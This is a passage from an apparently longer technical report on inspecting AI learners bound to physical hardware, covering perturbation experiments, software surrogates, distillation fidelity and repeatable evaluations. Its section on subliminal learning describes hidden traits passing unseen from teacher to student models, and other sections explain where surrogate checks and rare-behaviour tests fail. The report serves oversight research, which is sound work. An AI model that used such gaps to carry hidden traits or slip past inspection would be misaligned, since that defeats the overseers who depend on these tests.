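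Jonas and Kording could observe every transistor and repeat any experiment exactly, so none of these failures was due to noise or lack of access. An inspector who uses the same methods on a physical device can expect to do worse. Jonas and Kording thought better experiments would have helped, particularly ones that made the processor repeat a single operation, and that better theories would have helped too. Someone who knows that processors contain circuits for addition, for example, can look for one.

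### Replies and better experiments

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, attribute part of the problem to disabling only one element at a time. They evolved a small neural network to play Space Invaders, then disabled its neurons and connections, first one at a time and then in many combinations. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections made little difference to the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. Tests of single neurons had therefore missed an important connection.

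The combined method estimates each element's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It disables a random group of the other elements, measures how much the score changes when that element is disabled too, and averages that change over many such groups. Neuron 0 was the most important in the network by this measure. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found pairs in which disabling one element made up for the loss of the other.

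This method needs many runs. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 512 samples per element for the single tests and 1,000 for the combinations. With 512 runs per condition, the formula above gives a good chance of detecting effects as small as about 18% of the noise, before any correction for testing many elements. The network was also tiny and entirely digital, so they could disable and restore any group of elements without risk. On an analog device, the builders would need to have included a switch for each element.

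Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, accepts that neuroscientists should test their methods, but thinks artificial neural networks are better test cases than a microprocessor. These networks are more like brains, and because training sets their weights, nobody knows in advance how they work. This helps because a researcher who already knows the answer may credit the method with finding it. Lindsay would instead judge a method by whether the explanation it suggests correctly predicts the results of new experiments. Inspectors could apply the same standard to device-bound learners, and could try their tools on a simulated circuit before risking the original.

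*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* describes the successful analysis of a fruit fly circuit with fewer than 100 neurons that tracks the direction the fly's head is facing. The researcher worked out the circuit's effective layout, then searched for connection strengths that would make it behave as observed. The circuit's small size and known function helped. Because the strengths were optimised rather than measured, the result shows how a circuit with that layout could work, but the fly's own connections may differ.

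Disabling parts can mislead, partly because an experiment may establish that a part affects the behaviour without establishing what the part does, a distinction Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The brief silencing disrupts singing by upsetting other regions that depend on the silenced one. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) from a language model, later components partly compensate. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to specify the operation they think a part performs and to predict which signals should and should not change when they interfere with it.

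Compensation can also hide a part's importance completely. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) examines a method for solving equations with networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by short pulses. Disabling neurons did not affect overall accuracy until the disabled proportion reached a threshold, which was higher in networks with more neurons for each point of the problem. In a separate test, deleting the pulses from a random 90% of neurons at each step made no appreciable difference, because the neurons adjusted their firing rates to compensate. An inspector who disabled these neurons one by one might conclude that none of them mattered.

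### Would brain-like hardware be easier to understand?

In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue that some unconventional hardware could be easier to interpret than today's networks. Fast links between digital processors encourage designs in which every part depends on many others. Slower links would force each node to do more of the computation itself, so an inspector could assign functions to particular places in the hardware. They reason mainly by analogy with simple statistical models such as decision trees, in which a person can follow each decision. They also want training to penalise complicated interactions between features.

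Thompson's circuit suggests that this penalty matters more than short connections do. The circuit's cells were wired only to their immediate neighbours, and just 32 cells mattered, yet two researchers with full control of the chip could not completely explain the circuit. Nothing in its evolution had discouraged interactions between the cells. Local wiring may still make hardware easier to control, since an inspector can disable one region at a time.

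Spiking hardware with simple digital rules allows a more formal approach. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, represent such a network as a set of logical statements about which signals cause which others. They tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a program that solves logic problems to look for a set of pixels that is enough to account for the network's answer. Unlike SHAP, a popular method for scoring the importance of inputs, their method guarantees that an explanation contains no completely irrelevant pixels. But the guarantee applies to the logical model, so it covers a physical chip only if the chip follows the same rules. It is reasonable to assume this of ordinary digital circuits used as intended, but on an analog device an inspector would have to test it by measurement.

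## Building a software surrogate and checking what it can stand for

Experiments on the original device are slow and noisy, and some risk damaging it. An inspector can instead build a surrogate, a software model that imitates the device, and experiment on that. The inspector can compute exact gradients on the surrogate, repeat a run perfectly and copy the surrogate like any other file. But whether a finding about the surrogate also holds for the device depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate matches the device, which is separate from how well the surrogate does the task.

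### Four ways to build a surrogate

The routes differ in how much of the device the inspector can measure. The first two in the table produce a digital twin, and the last can produce one too. A digital twin is a surrogate that models the device's physics or internal signals as well as its outputs.

| Route | Data needed | What the fitting minimises | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based twin | The design, and calibration measurements | Error in the predicted responses | The equations omit something that matters |
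| Twin corrected with measured data | The same, and many measurements of the whole device | Error in the predicted outputs | The correction holds only near the conditions measured |
| Distillation from outputs alone | Inputs and outputs, preferably with a score for every possible answer | Difference between the two sets of output probabilities | The surrogate does the task well but disagrees with the device |
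| Distillation with internal signals | The same, and recordings of internal signals for each input | Difference in outputs plus error in the predicted signals | The signals match but have different causes |

For a physics-based twin, the inspector writes down equations y = f(x; θ, d), where x is the input, θ the recorded settings, and d the constants peculiar to one chip, such as losses and offsets. Fitting means choosing the d that minimises

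Σ ‖y_measured − f(x; θ, d)‖²

over the calibration measurements. The equations supply most of the structure, so a few measurements may be enough, but no choice of d can make up for an effect that the equations leave out. *Comparison of Models for Training Optical Matrix Multipliers in Neuromorphic PICs* (2021) describes a photonic chip whose heaters also warmed their neighbours. A neural network trained on measurements was significantly more accurate than simple physics-based models of this chip. Cem, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven Modeling of Mach-Zehnder Interferometer-based Optical Matrix Multipliers*, got the same result on a fabricated chip that multiplies by three-by-three matrices. Stray heating gets worse as designers pack more interferometers onto a chip, so simple equations will probably do less well on larger devices.

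A corrected twin combines the two approaches. In *Addressing Data Scarcity in Optical Matrix Multiplier Modeling Using Transfer Learning* (2023), researchers trained a neural network first on synthetic data from approximate equations, then on measurements from the chip. With averaging over several such networks, the typical error in the matrix weights fell below 1 decibel using only a quarter of the available measurements. One decibel is a factor of about 1.26 in optical power, which may be good enough for programming a chip but is a large error for an inspector who wants a copy. The chip also had only nine weights.

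Distillation from outputs needs no knowledge of the hardware. The device produces a raw score z_j for each possible answer, and the inspector converts the scores to probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ).

The temperature τ is a number that the inspector chooses. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that the less likely answers count for more. If q_j are the surrogate's probabilities, calculated in the same way, the loss to minimise is

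L = −τ² Σ_j p_j log q_j.

If the device reveals only its chosen answer, the inspector has to set that answer's probability to 1 and the others to 0, which discards information about how close the other answers came to being chosen.

An inspector who can also record internal signals adds a second term to the loss:

L + λ Σ_k ‖h_k − M_k g_k‖².

Here h_k is the signal at measurement point k in the device, g_k is the signal at the matching point in the surrogate, M_k is a fitted matrix that translates between them, and λ sets how much the internal match counts. The internal match requires measurement points and some idea of what they correspond to. Yu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (2024) that some physical networks, such as random clusters of nanoparticles, may have no identifiable neurons or synapses.

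### Twins left over from training

Physics-aware training relies on a digital model of the device, so anyone who trains a device this way will have a digital twin that an inspector should ask for. The inspector should not assume that the twin is accurate, because a model can predict the device's outputs poorly and still supply the rough gradient that Momeni and colleagues consider sufficient for training.

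Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, introduced the method with a network that recognises spoken vowels by sending shaped laser pulses through a crystal. The signal goes through five such steps, with about 250 physical parameters in all. They describe their digital model of the optical process, which included the noise, as "remarkably accurate". But when they trained the network on the model alone and loaded the settings into the hardware, it classified at most about 40% of the vowels correctly. When they used the real hardware for the forward pass during training, it reached 93%. Wright and colleagues attribute the failure to small errors that compound from one layer to the next and grow as training proceeds. A digital model can therefore be accurate for each step and still predict the whole network's behaviour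 poorly.

Xu and colleagues trained settings for their microring chip on a crude software model that ignored noise, stray heating and the uneven gain of an amplifier. The settings still kept a high accuracy on the chip because sharpness-aware training made them tolerant of the model's errors. Good performance on the chip after training on a software model is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate.

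Some newer methods do without a twin. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck*, train each layer separately to maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z),

where X is the network's input, Y the right answer, Z the layer's measured output, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The layer learns to keep what helps with the answer and discard the rest, and β sets the balance. The Physical Information Bottleneck, as they call it, still uses a digital computer to calculate gradients for the trainable parameters, but it needs no auxiliary model of the device. On a memristor chip it averaged 96.3% on handwritten digits. Networks trained entirely in software fell from 96.4% to 94.0% when the researchers loaded them onto the same chip.

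How much this method gives an inspector to examine depends on the hardware. For the memristor chip, Wang and colleagues still used the standard formula for a crossbar, which amounts to a rough digital twin. In their optical network, light scatters through a disordered medium and a trainable digital layer processes the result. They never measured how the medium transforms the light, so an inspector could copy the digital layers but would have no description of the optics between them.

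Retraining can also make an existing twin obsolete. When one of the memristor chip's converters broke, accuracy dropped to 73.5%, and Wang and colleagues restored it to over 90% by training the later layers on the corrupted signals. A twin built before the fault would not include the broken converter or the retrained weights.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

The weakest claim for a surrogate is that it gives the same outputs as the device on the inputs tested. Comparing the two directly is enough to establish this, to within the device's noise.

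A claim about untested inputs needs an argument that connects them to the tested ones. If the inspector tested a random sample of the inputs the device receives in use, they can use ordinary statistics to extend the result to the rest of those inputs, but not to other kinds, such as those an attacker would construct.

The strongest claim is that the surrogate and the device work by the same mechanism. Outputs alone cannot support this claim, because different mechanisms can give the same answers, as the optical circuits in the simulated banknote task did on unfamiliar chips. Evidence about mechanism has to come from interventions, in which the inspector disables or alters corresponding parts of the device and the surrogate and checks whether both change in the same way.

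A surrogate whose internal signals closely match the original's may still give different outputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) compared the internal signals of image classifiers with those of students distilled from them. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, three stages of the networks scored between 0.885 and 0.939, but the students' predictions differed from those of the original classifiers on about 23% of test images.

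### Measuring fidelity

Stanton and colleagues use two measures of fidelity. Agreement is the proportion of inputs on which teacher and student give the same top answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares all the probabilities:

D = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij),

where p_ij and q_ij are the probabilities that teacher and student give to answer *j* on input *i*. It is zero only if the two match completely, and it can reveal a difference that has not yet changed the top answer.

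Two good classifiers can agree often even if neither has learned anything from the other. If one independently trained model is right on 95% of inputs and another on 75%, both are right, and so agree, on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore train a control, a second student distilled in the same way from an unrelated teacher. The first student's agreement with its teacher is evidence of copying only to the extent that it exceeds the control's. For a device-bound learner, the natural control is a surrogate of another chip that learned the same task. If this control agrees with the device as well as the device's own surrogate does, the inspector has modelled only the task.

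Noise limits how often any surrogate can agree with the device. If the device answers yes-or-no questions and gives its usual answer to each one 90% of the time, two runs of the device will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. A noiseless surrogate that always gives the usual answer will agree with a run of the device on 90%. A surrogate can therefore agree with the device more often than two runs of the device agree with each other, without any error in the test.

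### Students that do well but disagree with their teachers

Stanton and colleagues mostly studied the easiest case for copying, in which the student has the same design as its teacher and could in principle match it perfectly. When they distilled a small digit classifier using enough examples, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images, including images the teacher got wrong.

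Training a student to copy its teacher worked much less well with ResNet-56, a larger network, on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Agreement between the two stayed below 80% even with the largest set of examples. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86%, and a simple one reached 84.5%. Students of an unrelated teacher often did nearly as well. With a small set of examples, students of a single network were more accurate than their teacher, which was possible only because they had failed to copy it.

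Larger students matched their teachers only slightly better, and the mismatch also appeared with another network design, a larger set of photographs, and text. A shortage of examples was not the main cause, since students often failed to match their teachers even on the examples they had trained on. With heavily altered images, agreement on the training examples fell to 60%. Training a smaller network for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training examples only from 79.0% to 83.3%. More varied examples give the student more information about the teacher, but it is harder for the student to fit them all.

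Starting the student closer to the teacher's final weights did help. When its starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random numbers, the student reached nearly 100% agreement on the training examples. With 25% or less of the teacher's final weights, it settled on a poor match. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement.

This result is encouraging for inspectors who can read a device's learned state. A readout with an error of a few per cent is far closer to the true weights than that mixture was. The inspector could set the surrogate's initial weights from the readout and use distillation to correct the remaining errors, much as the LessWrong post on Hinton suggested for scanned chips. The evidence comes from digital networks, though, and the method works only if the surrogate has the same layout as the device.

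Later papers leave the main finding in place but disagree about how much fidelity matters for performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, across several image datasets, distillation helped more when the student agreed more with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. In either case, an inspector offered a surrogate with excellent test scores still has to ask how closely it agrees with the device.

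### Learning one chip's peculiarities from queries

Security engineers have tried to make hardware that nobody can imitate, and their failures show that queries alone can capture some device-specific behaviour. A physical unclonable function is a circuit that answers each numerical challenge with a response that depends on accidental differences between chips, so that the responses can serve as a fingerprint. In the arbiter type, two signals race through a chain of, say, 64 stages. Each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals go straight through a stage or swap paths, and the response records which one arrives first. The delays add up along the chain, so the response is

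r = sign(w · φ(c)),

where φ(c) is a list of 65 plus or minus ones that anyone can calculate from the challenge *c*, and *w* is a list of 65 numbers peculiar to the chip.

There are 2^64 possible challenges, but an attacker needs to estimate only those 65 numbers. In 2010, Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues showed with simulated chips that standard machine learning could predict about 99% of responses after training on a few thousand examples. They later confirmed such attacks with data from real silicon. If a chip combines several chains into one response, the examples and computing time needed for the attack rise steeply with the number of chains.

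The attackers succeeded because they knew the form of the equation and had few unknowns to find. An inspector of a crossbar also knows the form of the equations but has many more unknowns to find. Even the form may be uncertain for a circuit that settles as a whole. A surrogate with 99% accuracy still gets one response in a hundred wrong, and those errors could include every response that matters for safety.

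### Hidden traits

Distillation can transfer traits that the examples do not seem to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a language model that it loves a certain animal and have it continue lists of numbers. They delete everything except the numbers and train a second model on them. The second model sometimes names the same animal when asked for its favourite.

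Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by a shared starting point. A simplified version of their argument supposes that teacher and student start with the same weights and that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student now learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. With a squared-error loss, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size and the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

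Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the inputs are about, and the teacher's other traits can come along. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the two models is no longer Δ, and the argument fails.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether this holds beyond the first step. They used a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs. When they removed the part of each training step that also improved digit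 classification, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance. The match on the three extra outputs still improved just as before, so an inspector who compared only those outputs could not have told the two kinds of student apart.

Researchers disagree about whether the shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because teacher and student must have the same internal structures linking the trait to the numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found transfer across different models, but it was much weaker than within one model.

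*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides the best evidence that transfer does not strictly require a shared start. Its experiments varied the starting weights, training data and design of small language models. When teacher and student were copies of the same model and the student learned from number lists, the student's preference for the animal exceeded every control's in 97% of runs. Among those runs, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, these figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points. But when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. A shared start therefore makes transfer much stronger in one common setting, but transfer may still occur without one.

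The effect is also erratic. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did get it with full training in a smaller model. The effect depended on the wording around the question too. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student with a hidden preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the prompt opened with the same standard instruction as in training, and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

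Some of this is good news for an inspector, who wants the surrogate to inherit the device's hidden traits. That is probably most likely if the device began as a digital model and the surrogate starts from the same file. But all these experiments used digital teachers, and transfer was often partial or missing, so a trait's absence from the surrogate is poor evidence that the device lacks it. The same effect is a hazard for an engineer who distils an ageing device into its replacement, because removing suspicious examples may not keep an unwanted trait out of the new machine.

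### Counting agreement on failures

Suppose a device fails on 50 of 10,000 test inputs, and a surrogate gives the right answer on all 10,000. The surrogate agrees with the device on 99.5% of the inputs but reproduces none of the failures, so it is useless to an inspector looking for them.

A second surrogate reproduces 45 of the 50 failures but also fails on 100 inputs that the device handles correctly. It disagrees with the device on 105 inputs, so its agreement is only 98.95%. It is still a much better tool, because the inspector can test all 145 inputs it fails on with the device and find 45 real failures. The only drawback of the 100 false alarms is the time needed to check them.

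The inspector should therefore report two further figures: the proportion of the device's failures that the surrogate reproduces (90% here) and the proportion of the surrogate's failures that also occur on the device (31%). Both are uncertain when failures are few. Even if a surrogate reproduced all 50 observed failures, it could be missing up to about 6% of such failures in general, at 95% confidence. Collecting more than 50 may take a great many queries, which is a problem for any evaluation of rare behaviour.

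### A validation protocol

1. Write down the claim that the surrogate is to support and the disagreement it can tolerate. Freeze learning on the device, and record the date, the temperature and the supply voltages.
2. Run the device twice on the same inputs to measure its noise.
3. Compare device and surrogate on held-out inputs, a random sample from the device's intended use that played no part in building the surrogate. Report agreement, divergence and the control surrogate's results.
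4. Compare them on adversarial inputs. Use the surrogate's gradients to construct inputs that make it fail, and try these on the device.
5. Make matched interventions on both, if the claim concerns the mechanism.
6. Report agreement on failures separately.
7. Set an expiry date, and the range of temperatures within which the results hold.

Adversarial inputs built from one surrogate can expose only failures that the surrogate shares with the device. To look for other failures, the inspector can train several surrogates from different starting weights and send the device the inputs on which they disagree. At least one surrogate must be wrong about what the device does on each of these inputs, so they are a better use of the device's time than random ones.

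For the matched interventions, the inspector chooses parts at random, clamps each one on both the device and the surrogate, and compares the changes in output. Interventions used to build the surrogate do not count. By the earlier formula for noisy experiments, detecting an effect as large as the noise takes 16 runs per condition, so testing 20 parts against a shared set of 16 unclamped runs takes 336 runs. The inspector should include some parts that appear unimportant in the surrogate, because Thompson's evolved circuit depended on cells with no apparent connection to its output. A surrogate distilled from outputs alone may have no parts that correspond to the device's. If so, it cannot pass this test, and the inspector should not use it to make claims about mechanism.

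The expiry date is estimated by repeating a fixed set of inputs and measuring how fast agreement declines. If agreement is 99.0% on the first day and 98.7% a week later, and the claim requires at least 98.0%, a steady decline would reach the limit about 23 days after the first test. This estimate is rough because, with 10,000 inputs, chance alone typically moves each figure by 0.1 points. Drift is often fastest soon after programming, so a surrogate built later may last longer.

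A surrogate can become invalid before that date if conditions change or the device resumes learning. Xu and colleagues report from earlier work that a temperature change of 0.2 °C cut a photonic network's accuracy from a theoretical 99.0% to 67.0%. A surrogate fitted before such a change would greatly overstate the device's accuracy afterward. Once someone lifts the plasticity freeze and the device learns further, the surrogate describes an earlier state of the device, and the inspector has to repeat the comparison before relying on it again.

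### What may rest on a surrogate

A surrogate is safest when used to find inputs to test on the device. An inspector can search millions of inputs in software and try the few hundred most worrying ones on the device. Any failure the device repeats is real even if the surrogate is inaccurate, so the inaccuracy only wastes time.

A surrogate can also support claims about average performance, provided that the inputs are a fair sample and the expiry date has not passed. If the surrogate is 94% accurate and agrees with the device on 99% of the same inputs, the device's accuracy must be between 93% and 95%. For rare failures, the same reasoning gives a range too wide to be useful. If the surrogate fails on 0.1% of inputs and disagrees with the device on 1%, the device's failure rate could be anything from zero to 1.1%.

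An inspector should use a twin to explain how the device works only for the parts, inputs and conditions in which matched interventions on the twin and the device gave results that agreed. The inspector should call any wider explanation a hypothesis.

A surrogate cannot support the claim that a device has no dangerous behaviour, because the behaviour may not have carried over to the surrogate. This limit will matter most after an incident, if the device is gone and only the surrogate remains. A surrogate of a frozen device also cannot predict how the device will learn from further training. Two memristors with the same conductance can respond differently to the next round of training, and a model fitted only to their present outputs does not capture that difference.

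## Running evaluations that others can repeat

A surrogate cannot establish that a device lacks a dangerous behaviour, so the most important tests have to run on the device itself. An outsider who doubts a test result can repeat the test on a model with a weight file by loading the file and asking the same questions. If the learner is bound to its device, the outsider can rerun the test on that device, run it on another device of the same design, or repeat the whole training and test the newly trained device.

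### What each repetition shows

| Repetition | What agreement shows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Same device, same learned state | The measurement is stable | Whether other devices behave this way |
| Another device with the same settings | The result does not depend on one chip's flaws | Whether another training run would produce it |
| The whole training | The training method reliably produces the behaviour | What any untested device does |

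Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, measured how much a network's accuracy varied between runs on one chip and between chips. They trained a small network in software to tell which way an arrow points in an 8 by 8 image, then built its weights into the chip as capacitors of fixed sizes. They ran 4,078 test images through each of five randomly chosen chips, ten times per chip. Accuracy on any one chip varied between runs with a standard deviation below 0.14 percentage points, or about six images. The chips' average accuracies were between 0.84 and 2.18 points below the software's, so the best and worst chips differed by about 55 images. Testing only one chip ten times would therefore have given a very repeatable score that was slightly wrong for the other chips.

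Individual answers were less repeatable than the scores. On 9.7% of the images, at least one chip disagreed with the software in at least one run. For most of these images, the voltages inside the chip were nearly tied. An outsider who repeats an evaluation should therefore compare the answers case by case, as in a transfer test.

These chips are an easy case because they never learn. Dupuis and colleagues simulated learning on memristors by replaying programming steps measured on 1,268 real devices, and repeated each training run five times from different random starting points. When backpropagation updated the weights after every digit image, accuracy averaged 56.5% and varied widely between runs. Averaging each update over 256 images raised it to 96.3%. Their own local learning rule reached 93.2% when it updated the weights after every image. With exact digital weights, both methods scored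 at least 98.6%, whether they updated after every image or every 256. One good result from training on imperfect hardware is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, and how weak depends on the learning rule.

Repeating a physical device's training on the same device overwrites what it originally learned. Repeating the training on a different device changes the hardware as well as the random variation in training, so nobody can tell which caused a difference in the outcome. Separating the two effects requires several training runs on each of several devices. For a device that learned in the field, it also requires a record of everything the device learned from, in order.

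Momeni and colleagues list reproducibility and transparency among the advantages of in-silico training, and describe some in-situ systems as delicate, expensive and harder to replicate. Anyone can repeat the digital training and get the same settings, but they still have to measure how a particular chip behaves with those settings.

### The cost of having one original

If a behaviour occurs independently in a fraction *p* of queries, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance,

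n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries takes about 300,000 queries to find. One device answering one query per second needs about three and a half days to run them, while a thousand copies of a digital model, each answering at the same rate, need five minutes.

Measuring how often the behaviour occurs takes much longer than seeing it once. An estimate with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences, or 10 million queries. A thousand copies would finish in under three hours, but the single device would need 116 days, during which it would probably drift. To find out whether a repair had halved the rate, an inspector would then have to repeat the measurement.

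How long serial testing takes depends on the device's speed. The arrow classifier reads its 64-bit images one bit at a time at 1 MHz, so loading 300,000 of them takes about 20 seconds. But serial testing is a serious obstacle for a system that writes long answers or acts in the physical world. Buying more devices of the same design doesn't help unless the learned settings transfer to them, because devices that learned separately are different learners.

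Forecasting could reduce the number of queries an evaluation needs. A query that seems harmless may still produce a bad answer once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability *p* for every query in a small test set and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the fraction scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten.

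The method is less useful on a device that outputs only its answers. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specified harmful answer, which a digital model can compute in a single pass. Without access to probabilities, an inspector has to ask each query many times. Asking 900 queries 100 times each takes 90,000 runs, as many as the larger set would have taken, and would still miss most harmful answers with probabilities well below 1%. Forecasting saves time only if the hardware exposes its output probabilities and the test queries resemble those in real use. The forecasts also depend heavily on which queries are in the test set, since only ten of them determine the fitted line.

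### When the test changes the system

If a device keeps learning while an inspector tests it, it may learn from the test questions. Suppose its accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 90% over a chemistry test followed by an equally hard law test of the same length. It will average 82.5% on chemistry and 87.5% on law. The inspector might conclude that the device is better at law, but the scores would have been swapped if the law test had come first.

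The best way to make an evaluation repeatable is to freeze learning, if the hardware allows it. A frozen device can still drift, warm up or carry over traces of the previous input, so the inspector needs other precautions too. The results also describe the device only as it was when frozen. To study how it learns, the inspector has to let it learn, and can then repeat a trial only if there is a way to restore the earlier state.

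Randomizing the order of questions corrects for drift on average, as it does in clamping experiments, but a balanced order cancels steady drift exactly. If the inspector gives equal blocks of chemistry, law, law and chemistry questions, both topics have an average position of 2.5, so steady drift affects their average scores equally. Neither method works if one question changes the answer to another, for example by revealing a fact that the other asks for. Researchers would normally give each order to half their participants and compare the two groups, but here the inspector has only one system and can't copy it.

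Baseline items are fixed questions that the inspector repeats throughout the evaluation to detect changes in the device. If none of the answers to 300 baseline items changes, fewer than 1% of answers to similar questions have changed, at 95% confidence. A device that is still learning may improve on these items through repetition, so they should not count towards its accuracy. The published record should also include the items' order and timing so that an outsider can repeat the whole procedure.

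Output probabilities make a more sensitive baseline than answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends a language model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the test compares the average log probabilities before and after a given date, then shuffles the measurements between the two groups many times. If the real difference exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed. In trials on five open models, this detected changes as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although training a small add-on was harder to detect. One letter is enough because fine-tuning usually alters weights throughout a digital model. An analog device can change in just one region, so its inspector should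 use a varied set of inputs.

Some tests damage the device or permanently alter what it has learned. Inspectors can run these tests on separate devices to study the design, such as how much heat or how many reads a memory cell survives. They cannot find an ability hidden in the original's learned state by testing a separate device, so they have to run any such test for that ability on the original, after all the other tests.

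### Devices as the unit of sampling

Ten thousand questions put to one device are a large sample of its answers but a sample of one device. A simple model treats a measured score as the design's average, plus a deviation peculiar to the device, plus a deviation peculiar to the run. If *k* devices each complete *r* runs, the variance of the overall average is

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kr),

where σ_b is the standard deviation between devices and σ_w the standard deviation within one device. More runs reduce only the second term.

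For the arrow classifier, σ_w was below 0.14 points, and the range across the five chips suggests that σ_b was about 0.6. One run on each of five chips would estimate the design's accuracy with a standard error of about 0.3 points, compared with about 0.6 for thousands of runs on a single chip.

Suppose a device fails if it gives a dangerous answer to any question in a fixed test. An inspector can test 59 randomly chosen devices from a factory, the same number that a transfer test needs to catch a one-in-twenty fault. If 5% or more of the factory's devices would fail, the chance that all 59 pass is at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. If all 59 pass, the inspector can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If one device fails, the same claim requires a sample of 93 with no other failures. Claiming a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence requires 299 devices with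 no failures.

The devices have to be a random sample of those the factory ships. A sample of 59 chosen by the manufacturer proves little, and 59 devices cut from the same silicon wafer may share a fault or a strength that other wafers lack. The calculation also assumes that the test always catches a bad device. If it catches only 80% of them, the same 59 passes support an upper limit of about 6% on the share of bad devices.

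This result certifies a production line but not any one device, because up to 5% of devices could still fail and the buyer's might be among them. The certificate is weaker still for a device that has learned in the field. The 59 devices shared its design and factory settings but not its experiences, which may be the source of the behaviour in question. Even two devices with identical experiences might learn different things, since Dupuis and colleagues found that the variability of the programming steps differed markedly between devices.

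An inspector could instead recall 59 randomly chosen devices after a year of use. If all of them pass, the limit applies to devices with similar histories. This helps a regulator overseeing a large fleet, but it doesn't test the buyer's own device, and a laboratory with one large machine has no fleet to sample.

Certifying an individual device requires testing that device. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) does this for a group of imperfect analog chips that make different mistakes. Its method characterises each chip separately, selects one, and calculates a statistical guarantee for when to accept that chip's answers. Such a guarantee assumes that the chip will keep behaving as it did when tested, so the chip has to be tested again after it learns.

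### Digital evaluations are not exactly repeatable either

One could object that digital models do not meet this standard. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a language model answered the same request 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable next token. The answers should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

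The answers differed because of rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,230 + 4 as 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,240. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how its processors divide up long sums. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of addition the same regardless of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

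Changing the type of processor has a larger effect. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three language models on three types of graphics processor. Depending on the model and test, the text differed between at least two of the processors for 31% to 100% of problems. Calculating with more precise numbers reduced this to at most 0.51%. Also fixing the order of addition in most of the network reduced it to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem still differed because the order was not yet fixed in part of the network.

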